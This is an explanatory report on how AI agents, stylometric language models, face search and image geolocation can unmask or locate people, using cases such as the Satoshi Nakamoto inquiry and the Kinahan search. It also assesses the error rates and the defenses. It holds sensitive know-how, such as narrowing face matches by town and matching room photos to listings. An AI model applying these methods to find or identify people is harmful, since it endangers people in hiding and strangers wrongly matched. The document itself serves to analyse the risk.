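The same ability has many legitimate uses. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a search system that the *New York Times* built for the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Reporters often gave it a name and asked for a profile, and it returned what the documents contained about that person, who else appeared alongside them, and what earlier coverage had missed. They requested more than 60 such profiles in the first weeks. They also asked for timelines of contact between two people and for maps of the network around a name. The agent that exposed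 a volunteer's affair also did so by comparing timelines, so the method alone doesn't show whether the user is a reporter or a stalker.

### When the dossier is wrong

Nearly 97% of the volunteers who read their dossiers found at least one error. Researchers checked 20 dossiers more closely and found that about 3% of the statements were false; they could not decide about another 2%. These figures are consistent because the dossiers are long. If each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false, a text with 115 statements has about a 97% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.97), and a dossier of 12,800 words can contain many more statements than that.

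Some of the agent's mistakes were funny, such as taking a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating professional achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. In a dossier of 300 statements, a hypothetical but plausible number, about nine would be false and about one of those could do serious harm.

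The volunteers could spot these errors because they were reading about themselves. An employer, a police officer or a jealous husband reading about someone else lacks that advantage, and the many correct statements around an error make it more believable. The person described would normally never see the dossier, so they could not correct it.

The average error rate probably understates the risk of error in the facts a pursuer cares about most. Many statements in a dossier are easy, such as where someone went to university, because the agent can read them directly from a page. An inferred address may depend on several guesses in a row. If the agent has a 90% chance of identifying each of the right sister, town, workplace and street, it gets all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Inventing a sister who doesn't exist would spoil every later step.

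A wrong address puts someone else in danger. Suppose the agent finds the flat that the nurse left six months ago, or the home of another woman with the same name. The woman who lives there has never heard of the man at her door, so she has no court order against him and no plan for his arrival, which a shelter would have helped the nurse make. If she tells him that his wife doesn't live there, he may think she is lying to protect his wife. Even if only 3% of addresses were wrong, a thousand of these searches would send 30 men to the homes of strangers. Grok's results suggest that careless searches would be wrong more often, since Futurism confirmed a current home address for only 10 or so of the 33 people.

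Few researchers have measured errors of this kind. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 of them named fabrication, where a model states something its sources do not support, as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source investigation system did this, and its figure of 4% came from favorable conditions that others cannot reproduce. The 3% from the dossiers is close, but it covers every kind of false statement and comes from a different kind of system, so the agreement means little. The reviewers found no shared test for comparing such systems. They recommend that models collect and sort information while human analysts remain responsible for checking it, which a newspaper or police force can do but a stalker is unlikely to.

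The review also gives a reason to be careful with scores from question-and-answer tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 91% right on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, while human experts averaged 72%. Another test had models sort through incoming reports, research them in depth and write up the results, as security analysts do. None of the models did the complex parts to a standard that analysts would accept. The 88 questions about the volunteers are closer to real work than a multiple-choice test because the agent had to find the answers itself, but somebody had still written the questions in advance, about people who could supply the answers.

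### Searching for someone who does not want to be found

None of the volunteers was in hiding. When someone flees and changes her name, the records under the old name mostly stop on the day she leaves, so an agent could write thousands of accurate words about her without learning where she is now.

Her husband would not need most of those words. Many of the 88 questions asked about the kind of thing he already knows, such as her parents, schools and former jobs. He needs to know where she lives now, and the agent's 78% score across all the questions does not measure how often it could find that. Paleka and colleagues say only that the agent "occasionally" recovered home addresses, and their volunteers were not hiding.

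Deception may not stop an AI agent's search. One volunteer planted false details online, and the dossier noted the attempt. Palmieri and colleagues report that the research they reviewed had tested agents only where nobody was working against them.

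## Can writing style give an author away?

Writing style can give an author away if the searcher has plenty of other text by the same person, or if an AI model was trained on plenty of it. Stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable writing habits, doesn't need the personal facts that let AI systems match accounts in bulk, so it can identify people who disclose very little about themselves. It is also easy to get wrong, and its mistakes can look as convincing as correct matches.

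### What the methods measure

Writers pick their nouns to suit the subject, but they use small words such as "the", "but" and "of" largely out of habit. Early stylometry counted these function words. In 2002 John Burrows, a literary scholar, proposed a measure called Delta for comparing two texts:

Δ(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(*A*) − *z*ᵢ(*B*)|

*n* is the number of different words counted, and *z*ᵢ(*A*) is how many standard deviations text *A*'s rate for word *i* is from the average of a comparison group. Suppose "but" makes up 0.5% of the group's words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If one text uses it at 0.7% and another at 0.4%, their *z* values are 2 and −1, and the word adds 3 to the sum. Two texts by the same person usually have a smaller Δ than two texts by different people.

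Short texts make these counts unreliable. Someone who uses "the" for 6% of her words will write it about 9 times in a 150-word post, but chance often moves that to 6 or 12, a rate of 4% or 8%. In 5,000 words, chance typically moves the rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Programs therefore add other features, such as punctuation and short runs of characters, which catch spelling, word endings and double spaces.

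Newer methods learn which features of a text to compare. One kind is trained on texts with known authors to produce similar embeddings for texts by the same person, whatever the subject. Another gives two texts to a language model and asks whether they have the same author, sometimes after training the model on thousands of examples.

### Same author or not?

How well writing style identifies an author depends on the question. Choosing among a few suspects is easiest. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed essays in *The Federalist*, which had to be by one of the two. Deciding whether two texts share an author is harder, because anyone could have written the second one. Finding one author among millions is harder still.

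*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes et al., 2026) compared the main methods for judging whether two texts have the same author, using a German fan-fiction site where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. To keep the programs from simply matching topics, the researchers paired forum posts by one author only if they came from different threads, and paired reviews only if they were of different stories. A language model trained on such pairs beat the best counting program and the best embedding on all seven test sets. When trained on a mixture of genres, it scored up to 0.77 on pairs from different genres.

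That score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Half the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. If precision and recall were both 77%, the model would wrongly answer "same author" for 23% of the pairs by different people. Scores fell by as much as 0.21 as the gap between two texts grew toward ten years. The spread of AI writing tools made no measurable difference, although other researchers had expected the tools to make people's styles more alike.

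### Naming a stranger from one text

A language model that has learned someone's writing style can identify their text without comparing it to samples of their writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples.

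The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been published, so no model could have memorized them. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had co-chaired the conference program and ran this test alone, without showing the reviews to the others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right for 49%, and an OpenAI model for 22%.

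Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Only 84% of those reviews came from people on the list, so the model identified the reviewer in about nine in ten of the reviews where the list included them. An employer's staff list is much shorter, though few employees have published as much as a machine-learning researcher.

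The models' stated confidence is also a fair guide to whether they are right. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. It also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 4 of the 29 under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000.

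Content can also give an author away. Public reviews revealed their author 80% of the time when they cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% of the time when they didn't. In another test, Opus 5.5 saw five keywords for each of 34 new papers in language research and named two people who worked on the topic. For 12% of the papers, one of the two was an author. That rose to 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the full text and was asked directly for an author. The full text also contains more about the research, so style can't explain all of the last increase. Whether style or content reveals the author matters little to someone who wants to stay anonymous, except that it determines which defenses can work.

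### Writers the models have never met

Journalists had noticed this ability months earlier. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Megan McArdle, another columnist, kept shortening her unpublished texts to see when the same model would stop recognizing her. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), it needed 1,441 words of one novel and 1,132 of another, but only 124 words of her eulogy for her mother.

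Both women have published a great deal. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, described himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet, and the model still identified him reliably. Piper then tested it on passages by friends who publish almost nothing under their own names, and it identified none of them.

Desai and colleagues measured the same pattern in Reddit comments and fiction. For the fiction, they used each author's reader ratings on Goodreads as a rough measure of fame.

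| Writer | Texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no other activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts and comments there | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 | 69% |
| Fiction author without a Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

On Reddit, the right answer was a username, which may itself be a pseudonym. The figures also varied by subject, from 79% in a programming forum to 13% in an anthropology forum.

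Obscure writers may not stay hard to identify for long. The researchers asked each model to rate its familiarity with each account, then let it reason for longer. For accounts Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, though this group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. For accounts it rated as unfamiliar, it identified none correctly until the highest setting, where accuracy was 8%.

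A nurse who has fled her husband and occasionally posts on a parenting forum would probably fall in one of the table's lower rows for Reddit. But her husband may have ten years of her emails and messages. He would need a model that can compare them with the posts of a few hundred local forum accounts, even if it has no prior knowledge of her. The tests without writing samples provide little evidence of how well that would work.

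### The search for Bitcoin's creator

The best-known recent attempt to identify an author by style concerns Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonym of whoever published the design for Bitcoin in 2008 and vanished in 2011. In April 2026 the *New York Times* argued that Nakamoto is Adam Back, a British cryptographer, who denies it.

*My quest to solve bitcoin's great mystery* (Carreyrou and Freedman, 2026) describes how John Carreyrou, the lead reporter, became suspicious of Back after watching his body language in a documentary. Carreyrou listed more than a hundred words and phrases that struck him in Satoshi's writing, searched for them in the X posts of a dozen or so usual suspects, and found that Back had used nearly all of them. He then asked Florian Cafiero, a computational linguist, to compare the Bitcoin design paper with academic papers by 12 suspects. Back's writing was the closest match,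 and that of Hal Finney, an American programmer who died in 2014, was almost as close. When Cafiero calculated the distance another way, other suspects were closer than Back. He called both results inconclusive.

The reporters then built their own method using the archives of three mailing lists on which Satoshi's likely acquaintances had written. Of the more than 34,000 users, they kept the 620 who had posted at least ten times and discussed digital money. An AI model, working from the newspaper's style rules, found 325 hyphenation errors in Satoshi's writing. Back had made 67 of the same errors, and the person with the next most had made 38. Among words that have no synonyms, Back also shared the most with Satoshi. Finally, the reporters removed anyone who lacked the other habits Carreyrou had noticed in Satoshi's prose, such as sometimes putting two spaces between sentences.

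This last step is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Carreyrou had found those habits by reading Satoshi alongside Back and keeping the ones they shared. Back was therefore certain to pass. If ten such habits each occurred independently in half of all writers, fewer than one of 620 people would be expected to have all ten by chance (620 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The filter would leave Back nearly alone even if he had never written as Satoshi, and it could have done the same for another suspect if Carreyrou had started with that person.

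The hyphen count is better evidence, since the AI model listed the errors from Satoshi's text alone. But the idea of counting hyphens also came from habits Carreyrou had already seen in Back. The other 258 errors do not appear in Back's posts. And people who spend years discussing the same technical subjects tend to spell the terms the same way. Back made that argument himself, attributing the overlap to "coincidence and similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests" (Quartz, 2026).

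How far a match should move anyone depends on how much likelier it is if the suspect is the author than if he isn't:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If Satoshi was one of the 620 and nothing else distinguished them, the odds against Back would start at 619 to 1. Evidence 100 times more likely if Back was the author than if he wasn't would raise the probability to about 14%, and evidence 10,000 times more likely would raise it to 94%. To find out which figure is closer, someone would have to run the same procedure on pseudonymous authors whose real names are known and count how often it picks the right one. The calculation also assumes that Satoshi posted to those lists under another name, and the method would produce a closest match even if he hadn't.

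Carreyrou has other evidence, and some of it is strong. Back invented Hashcash, a system that Bitcoin uses, and in the late 1990s he proposed much of what Bitcoin later became. Back has produced emails that Satoshi sent him in 2008, but Carreyrou suspects that Back wrote them to himself. Satoshi's prose is crisp, while Back rambles and makes typing errors. Carreyrou reads these differences as disguise, but if he also treats similarities as proof, no text could clear Back. In a short comment, *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing", and he gave no opinion of his own.

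Earlier attempts to identify Satoshi have gone badly. *Newsweek* named the wrong man in 2014, and in 2024 an HBO documentary named Peter Todd, a Canadian software developer, a claim Fortune (2026) calls dramatically wrong. Carreyrou and Freedman recount that Todd then showed *Wired* magazine photographs of himself skiing or exploring caves at times when Satoshi was posting online. Studies of Satoshi's writing style have contradicted one another, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, and one ranked Craig Wright high. Wright had claimed to be Satoshi, but in 2024 the High Court in London ruled that he was not and that he had forged documents on a large scale.

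Satoshi could settle the question by signing a message with one of his old private keys. That may not always be proof, because a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the keys to many of his early coins and let someone else sign.

### When the wrong person gets the blame

An employee wrongly accused of writing something has no private key that could settle the question. Piper expects that within a year or two a company will be able to paste an anonymous review from Glassdoor, a site where staff rate employers, into a model and learn who wrote it. Suppose a company with 400 employees compares such a review with everyone's emails, using a program that wrongly answers "same author" for 23% of pairs written by different people. It would flag about 92 people who didn't write the review, along with the writer if it recognized them. A program that was wrong for only 1% of those pairs would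 still flag about four innocent colleagues, and a manager who already dislikes one of them may blame that person without investigating further.

A wrong guess may also name someone who could plausibly have written the text. When Piper tested a friend's messages from a private chat group, the model named two other members of the group, both close friends of the writer. Tests on other passages and on another friend's writing produced the names of more mutual friends. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits from their friends. In an office, a wrong guess would then point to a close colleague who knows the same facts and uses the same jargon. One reader suspected that the model was starting from Piper and guessing people Piper knows, which the tests could not rule out.

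The reasons a model gives for its guess offer little protection against such mistakes. Claude justified one correct guess by claiming that people in Piper's movement famously love a certain film, which Piper doubts. Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in such explanations and found them mostly accurate, but a true statement about someone can still be weak evidence that she wrote the text.

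Someone could also frame a colleague on purpose by imitating their writing. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. The model knew 166 of the accounts well and had identified them from real comments. For 74 of these, it mistook at least one of its own imitations for the real user's writing. It never made this mistake for the 149 accounts that it neither knew well nor had identified. These results don't show whether people would fall for the imitations.

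### Hiding a style

People can disguise their writing by hand. In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked volunteers to hide their own habits or imitate another author. The stylometry of the time then identified them little better than chance, even though the volunteers were not professional writers. This may not hold for current language models, which also use what a text says. A disguise is manageable for a few paragraphs but hard to keep up over years of daily posts, because the writer has to avoid every old habit every time. Imitating a real person also directs suspicion at that person.

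Software can rewrite a text to disguise its author's style. Older programs swapped in synonyms or translated the text into another language and back, but *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) notes that the results often read badly or changed the meaning. Language models write more smoothly. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the style less recognizable while keeping the meaning, then asked two models to name the authors again.

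| Texts | Named correctly before | Named correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews, both models | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews, both models | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments, Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Research papers, Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Stories, Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting removed nearly two-thirds of the correct answers for private reviews but only about a tenth for research papers. Rewriting helped famous writers least. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 32 out of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it before rewriting, and an average of 27.5 after. The researchers did not repeat this test with Fable 5.2, which identifies nearly twice as many Reddit commenters, so a current attacker would probably do better than the results in the right-hand column.

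Letting AI write the whole text seems to hide the author better. Models identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of the public reviews that a detection program had labeled as AI-written. Those reviewers may differ from the others, however. Someone reporting a crime or asking for advice also usually can't leave the content to AI.

Some rewriting systems work in rounds. *GRASP* (2026) describes a procedure in which one step guesses the author's personal details from the text, the next rewrites whatever revealed them, and a third checks that the text still has the same meaning and is readable. Running this on one's own computer avoids sending the original text to a company, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that methods of this type can ruin a text's usefulness when they use the smaller models that a personal computer can run.

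An invented forum post shows what rewriting leaves behind:

*Before:* "Honestly the night shifts on the dialysis ward have been a godsend since we moved up here in March, and my eldest is swimming again on Tuesdays!!"

*After:* "Since our move in March, working nights on the dialysis ward has been a great help, and my older child has resumed swimming on Tuesdays."

The rewrite removes "honestly", "godsend" and the double exclamation mark, and adds the missing comma. But a husband who knows that his wife is a dialysis nurse, that she left in March and that their daughter swims would still recognize her. A safer version might be "My job has helped since the move, and my child has gone back to a favorite sport." That would also be a worse post, because readers who could have advised her on combining night shifts with children would not know she needs advice.

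*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found a similar division when it tested rewritten interview transcripts against agents that search the web. Protection came mainly from removing a wider range of details, while carefully rewording the gaps kept the transcripts useful. Another defense adds a string of text that makes a model refuse to draw conclusions about the writer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combined this with rewriting and cut correct guesses about personal traits from around 50% to under 5%. However, the defense worked only on models whose inner workings the defender can access, and a pursuer who notices the string can delete it.

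Average results don't show how safe any one writer is. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the finding that rewriting hides some authors much better than others. Most tests also rewrite and judge one text at a time, but a forum account holds many. Thirty rewritten posts of 150 words add up to 4,500 words, which is enough for counts of common words to become stable again if the rewriting leaves the same small habits in each post. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) therefore selects rewrites based on the whole account.

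## What can a photograph reveal about who and where someone is?

A photograph of someone's face can reveal their name if the web has another, named picture of them. The background can reveal where the photograph was taken, sometimes down to a particular house. Neither search depends on what a person has written, so both still work if she disguises her writing style or stops posting. Pictures taken by other people, such as the neighbor's street-party photograph of the nurse, work as well as her own.

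### How face search works

Face search begins with detection, in which a program finds and cuts out each face in a picture, so a photograph of a crowd can yield dozens of faces. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. Because the network learns a general way of describing faces, it also works on people who never appeared in the training photographs.

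A search service computes the embeddings of its whole collection, or gallery, in advance. When someone uploads a photograph, the service computes its embedding and looks for the closest ones in the gallery, a step called nearest-neighbor search. ROC (2025), an American company that makes face recognition software, reported searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware. At that speed, the same machine would need about six minutes to search 3 billion pictures. A service can go faster by using more machines, or by grouping similar embeddings and skipping the groups far from the uploaded photograph's embedding.

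A face search always finds a closest face in the gallery, even when the person isn't in it. Most systems therefore report no match below a minimum similarity, or threshold, much as the account-matching system made no guess below a minimum score. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition at its default threshold of 80%, and the system matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

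### How many strangers match

The expected number of false matches depends on the size of the gallery (*N*) and the false match rate (*f*), which is the chance that the system accepts two pictures of different people as the same person:

expected false matches = *N* × *f*

A face search of 3 billion pictures with a false match rate of one in a million returns about 3,000 pictures of the wrong people. Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, claims to have more than 70 billion images. At the same rate, a search of 70 billion would return about 70,000 wrong pictures. Some of those would show the same person, so the number of people wrongly matched would be smaller.

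Good photographs allow a much stricter threshold. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' software on large, non-public sets of photographs. According to the Federation's report, the best system in 2025 searched 1.6 million mugshots, returned a false match in about one search in 300, and missed about one in 2,000 of the people whose photographs were in the set. That is about two false matches per billion comparisons. If that rate held for 3 billion pictures, a search would return about six false matches instead of 3,000.

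The web is not made of mugshots, however. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates come from cooperative people whom an attendant photographed. Misses become much more common as the pictures get worse:

| What the system compared | How often it missed the right person |
|---|---|
| A mugshot with 1.6 million mugshots | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two mugshots, at a false match rate of one in a million | 1 in 500 |
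| A visa photograph with a picture from an airport-style kiosk, same software | 1 in 30 |
| Surveillance video with photographs of 10,202 people | right person not ranked first in about 1 in 2 |

The rows come from different tests, so only the broad pattern is reliable. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a review, is the source of the last row and also reports what happens when the gallery grows. With 202 people in the gallery, the software ranked the right person first in 62.0% of searches. After the researchers added 10,000 strangers, that fell to 48.4%, a loss of about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues found a loss of about nine points when they matched pseudonymous accounts. If the eight-point rate held up to 3 billion faces, the software would rank the right person first in about 5% of searches, but a test with 10,000 strangers is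 too small to support that projection.

The software keeps improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest mugshot search, which has a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in matching visa and border photographs.

The time between photographs still helps people in hiding. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) found that face recognition misses more matches as the years between two pictures increase, and Biometric Update's *Paravision joins podium for mugshot and webcam biometric accuracy* describes a NIST test on pictures up to 18 years apart. This gives some protection to a witness who moved away two decades ago, but almost none to a woman who left her husband last spring.

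False matches are also far more common for some groups. Among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, the average false match rate for West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was about 4.6 times the rate for men. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups is nearer 1.5 times in practice. If the larger figures apply to web searches, a search for a West African woman in hiding would return more false matches. This would make her harder to find, but someone looking for her could visit any of the wrongly matched strangers instead.

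### How a pursuer shortens the list

A pursuer can shorten a list of 3,000 false matches using things he already knows. Sex and rough age help less than in the earlier table about the parenting forum, because people who resemble the nurse are mostly women of about her age. Knowing her town helps much more. If the 3,000 were spread around the world in proportion to population, only one or two would live in Berlin, which has about 3.7 million of the world's 8 billion people. Lookalikes probably cluster where people share the same ancestry, so the real number might be 10 or 20, but he could still look through that many pictures in a few minutes.

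Suppose instead that he learns the town first, and collects 50,000 faces from the websites of its clubs, schools, employers and local newspapers. If he compares his wife's photograph with those faces at a false match rate of one in a million, he would expect 0.05 false matches. Almost any match would then be correct, and he could lower the threshold to catch blurred or half-turned faces. At one false match in 10,000, he would expect five wrong pictures, which he could reject by eye. Keeping the town secret therefore also makes it harder to find the nurse from her photograph.

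The same arithmetic applies to cameras in the street, including those in smart glasses. A wearer who wants to know when one particular woman walks past only has to compare each passing face with hers. With a false match rate of one in a million, 10,000 passers-by would produce 0.01 expected false alarms. Naming a stranger is much harder, because her face has to be compared with a gallery of billions, which again returns a list of thousands of candidates. The wearer can shorten that list by using the place where he saw her. Such a device would also often fail to recognize someone, because pictures of people who are moving and not facing the camera are worse than the kiosk pictures in the table.

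### The capoeira dancer in Berlin

German police announced the arrest of Daniela Klette in February 2024, after she had been a fugitive for decades. She was a veteran of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing German terrorist group. Before the arrest, Michael Colborne of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, had run a photograph from her wanted notice through several face search tools. The tools kept returning the same woman, who lived in Berlin under another name and often appeared in pictures of the city's scene for capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian mix of dance and martial art. James Harkin, director of the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London, tells the story in a *Washington Post* essay that the Greek broadcaster Skai published in translation in September 2026.

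According to German press reports, which a forum user called nicerdicer translated in part, the search followed a tip from a listener to a podcast about Klette, and one of the tools was PimEyes, a website that searches the open web for pictures of a face. Searching a billion pictures with a decades-old wanted notice could easily return a stranger, so a match that also fitted a lead in Berlin was much more convincing. The tools' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have compared the same pictures with similarly trained networks.

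Klette's false name didn't prevent the match because the tools compared only faces. The match relied on photographs that other people in her hobby took, not on anything careless she had written. Her case is only one success, and journalists rarely report searches that find nobody, so it can't show how often the method works on pictures that old.

### The Kinahans at the fight

The *Sunday Times* and Bellingcat searched for Christy Kinahan and his son Daniel, alleged leaders of an Irish drug cartel. The United States had offered a $5 million reward for each man in 2022. Harkin writes that the reporters combined PimEyes with older investigative methods. In March 2026 they published pictures of the two men at a mixed martial arts event in a Dubai arena the previous June, where about 6,000 people were watching, according to Dollimore (2026), in *Revealed*. The Irish Times' *Kinahans ‘trapped’*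 (2026) credits the pictures to Triller TV. Christy Kinahan was wearing a Panama hat that left his face visible.

The men had not vanished as completely as Klette. Irish police already believed that they had stayed in the United Arab Emirates for four years. Two years earlier, reporters had found that the father reviewed restaurants and hotels on Google under an alias, and Bellingcat's *Kinahan Cartel* (2024) used the reviews to trace his trips. The Irish Times (2024) reported that after Ireland introduced face recognition, it also exposed the family's fraudulently obtained passports. The arena pictures added a date and a place, and showed that the men felt safe in public.

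Daniel Kinahan was arrested in Dubai in April 2026, after Ireland and the Emirates had signed an extradition treaty, according to ICIJ's *Cartel boss Daniel Kinahan arrested in Dubai* (2026). By August he was in Ireland facing charges. Tryfonenko's *Drug lord Daniel Kinahan ran a cartel in Dubai for ten years* attributes his downfall to an old BlackBerry phone that police found, and there is no good reason to credit the face search with it.

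### Where the public interest ends

Harkin asks how far transparency should go in a civilized society, and where the public interest gives way to intrusion and morbid curiosity. He argues that even before AI, some of what journalists call open-source research was only surveillance with a public-interest excuse. That excuse is much stronger in some of his examples than in others. Klette and the Kinahans were wanted, so a government had already decided that finding them served the public. The historian Jürgen Matthäus used archives and face recognition to name the probable gunman in a notorious photograph of a Holocaust killing, which has clear historical value although no arrest could follow. Alex Baber, an amateur investigator, built an AI tool to identify the Zodiac Killer, a serial murderer whom American police never caught, and his accusation against the man he named came from the search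 itself.

Face search, like AI-written dossiers, works equally well for a reporter and a stalker. A man who uploads a photograph from his wedding gets the same quality of search as Colborne did with a wanted notice. Nobody can withdraw a face from pictures that other people have already published, whereas a court can keep a rap sheet private. Journalists can answer Harkin's question with editorial rules about whom they search for, but those rules do not bind other people who use face search.

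### When people check the match

Tools that return a list of candidates leave the final identification to a person, and people make mistakes with lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured this with 104 university students. Each student studied pictures of a man, took a one-minute break, and then looked for him among six photographs. In some lineups, the researchers had replaced him with the closest lookalike that face recognition software found among 500, 5,000 or 24,000 mugshots.

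The students wrongly picked the lookalike in 8% of lineups from the smallest gallery, 9% from the middle one and 20% from the largest. A bigger gallery holds better lookalikes, which makes the software's mistakes harder for a person to catch. Students who picked someone were also more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one (6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.4). The study used only eight target identities, all Black men, and its largest gallery was tiny compared with those police search. The search that led Michigan police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams covered 49 million photographs, and an examiner chose the ninth picture on a list of 243.

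Trained examiners also make mistakes when they match faces. In older research that Argueta and colleagues review, professional examiners were right about 70% of the time when they compared a photograph with the eight most similar out of more than a million passport pictures. Another study in their review found that better software makes the examiner's job harder, because its wrong candidates look more like the target.

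How much this matters to people in hiding depends on who is searching. A husband would seldom mistake a clear picture of someone else for his wife. But a criminal organization may send a man who knows a witness only from a courtroom photograph. He is in the same position as the students, except that his gallery holds billions of faces and he may shoot the wrong person. The Federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches. One of the people arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail because of a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Gatlin could eventually clear his name in court, but a person mistaken for a witness may not get that chance.

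### Working out where a picture was taken

Image geolocation infers a place from what a photograph shows. One method is to train a model on millions of photographs with known locations, so that it learns which features go with which places. The model combines features such as architecture, road markings, vegetation and soil color into a guess about a region or a city. General chatbots that accept photographs can reason about a scene in the same way. The place doesn't need to have appeared in any earlier picture.

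Even a rough location estimate can be useful. Suppose a model places a photograph within 25 kilometers of where it was taken, in a country about the size of Germany. A circle with that radius covers about 1,960 of the country's 350,000 square kilometers, or one part in 180, which provides about 7.5 bits of information. Someone who knew only the country can now narrow the search to a few towns, collect local photographs, and search them for one face.

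The second way compares a picture with an index of photographs whose addresses are known. Raven, a tool from Graylark Technologies formerly called GeoSpy, does this for the insides of buildings. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology site 404 Media, describes the company's demonstration videos. In one, a user uploads a picture of a washing machine and dryer from social media and chooses a region to search. Within seconds, the tool returns an Airbnb apartment in Charlotte, North Carolina, as its first result. A bathroom picture leads to a beach house on the rental site Vrbo, and a picture of a room leads to an address in San Francisco, along with other photographs that also appear on the property site Zillow. Another video shows the tool identifying a hotel.

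Raven finds distinctive features of a room and looks for the same room in other photographs, even those taken from a different angle or years apart. It does not need location data in the file, or an exact copy of the picture, which an ordinary reverse image search would look for. Ordinary features can be enough to identify a home when they are combined. Suppose one listed home in 50 has the same kitchen tiles, one in 40 the same cabinets, and one in ten the same window position above the sink. If these features are independent, about one home in 20,000 has all three, so a town with 20,000 listed homes would have about one matching kitchen.

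The independence assumption would fail in an apartment block where the same builder installed every kitchen, or in a hotel with 200 identical rooms. The tool could then identify the building but not the apartment or room, though the building may be enough for someone waiting outside.

The videos are promotional, and companies choose examples that work. They don't show how often Raven fails or returns the wrong house, or how well it works without a region to search. One video refers to a "city-specific property AI", and the Miami-Dade County sheriff's office had a model trained for that county, so coverage may be much better in some cities than others. Los Angeles police have also bought access. Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, presents the tool as a way to get leads from images of unidentified rooms in trafficking and exploitation cases, where finding a child may depend on someone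 recognizing the wallpaper in an abuse video.

If the nurse found her flat through an online advertisement, the landlord probably published pictures of the kitchen, and copies may stay online long after she moves in. A picture of her daughter's birthday cake on the counter could then lead to the flat, although it shows no face, window or street. Cox reports sales of Raven only to police, and an abusive husband may have no way to buy it. But the listings are public, and he could compare them with the picture himself if he knew the town. A tool like Raven would save him hours of looking and let him search towns he had no reason to suspect. The same risk applies to a picture taken inside a shelter, if the building was ever listed for sale or rent.

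### What protects a picture

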